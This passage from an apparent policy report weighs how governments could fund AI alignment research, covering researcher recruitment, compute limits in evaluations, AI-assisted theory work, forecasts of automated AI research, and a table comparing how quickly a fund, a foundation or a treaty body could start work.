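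A government fund is unlikely to outbid companies like OpenAI for engineers. It has a better chance with statisticians, economists and mathematicians who like their university jobs and would spend part of their time on alignment if someone paid for it. They cost less and can stay where they are, so most would not need a visa. A joint laboratory would depend much more on immigration rules because it would have to move its staff and their families to one place.

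Researchers also need enough computing power to get correct results. Models often perform better when an evaluator lets them work for longer, so a poorly funded team will underestimate what they can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) on each of its shorter cyber tasks but allows up to 100 million in its network simulations. It finds that scores would probably keep rising beyond that. A team that could afford only the lower limit might wrongly report, in good faith, that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

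### When AI does part of the research

AI systems may ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of their work. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory. It prefers theory partly because researchers have more ways to check whether a result is true, whereas in experiments they may only raise a test score. It hopes to raise larger sums once its AI-assisted research has succeeded.

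If Resolution is right, more of each grant will go to computing and less to salaries. A joint fund could prepare by letting teams move money between the two without asking permission. But the fund would also depend more on the United States. If access were cut off again, as it was in June, a research team would lose its AI assistants as well as the models it studies.

Models are still weak at some of the work a safety fund most needs. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They do best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. In the near term, automation will therefore probably do more for teams that prove theorems than for teams that decide what to test, and the fund will still need experienced people to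 make those decisions.

Meanwhile, automation is speeding up the development of the systems that safety researchers study. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

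Forecasts have shortened in response. Mowshowitz writes that full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design ever better successors, is less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow it down. The Astralis Foundation expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, with a serious possibility that it will come much sooner.

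These dates matter a great deal for the choice of institution. The following table assumes that governments start in December 2026 and take as long as their predecessors did. It shows how much time each institution would have before AI automated AI research:

| Date of automation | Fund like the Alignment Project | Foundation like CEPI | Treaty organisation like CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 5 months | None | None |
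| December 2030 | 3.4 years | 1.3 years | None |
| December 2036 | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 5.2 years |

Safety research would still be useful after research is automated. A fund that still had money and access to good models might then get far more research for each pound, which is a reason to keep a reserve. But people would need reliable ways to check what automated researchers produced, and they would have to develop these before automation. If forecasts of early automation are right, work on such checks is worth more now than the same work in 2030.

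If automation takes until the 2040s instead, the case for institutions that are slow to set up but long-lasting is much stronger. A laboratory that opened in 2032 could train a generation of researchers, and a treaty that protected its budget would be valuable. Members could still start a grant fund in 2027 and build a more permanent institution later, with researchers and reviewers who already knew one another. If governments waited for a treaty organisation before giving any grants, and the short forecasts turned out to be right, they would lose years that they could not make up.
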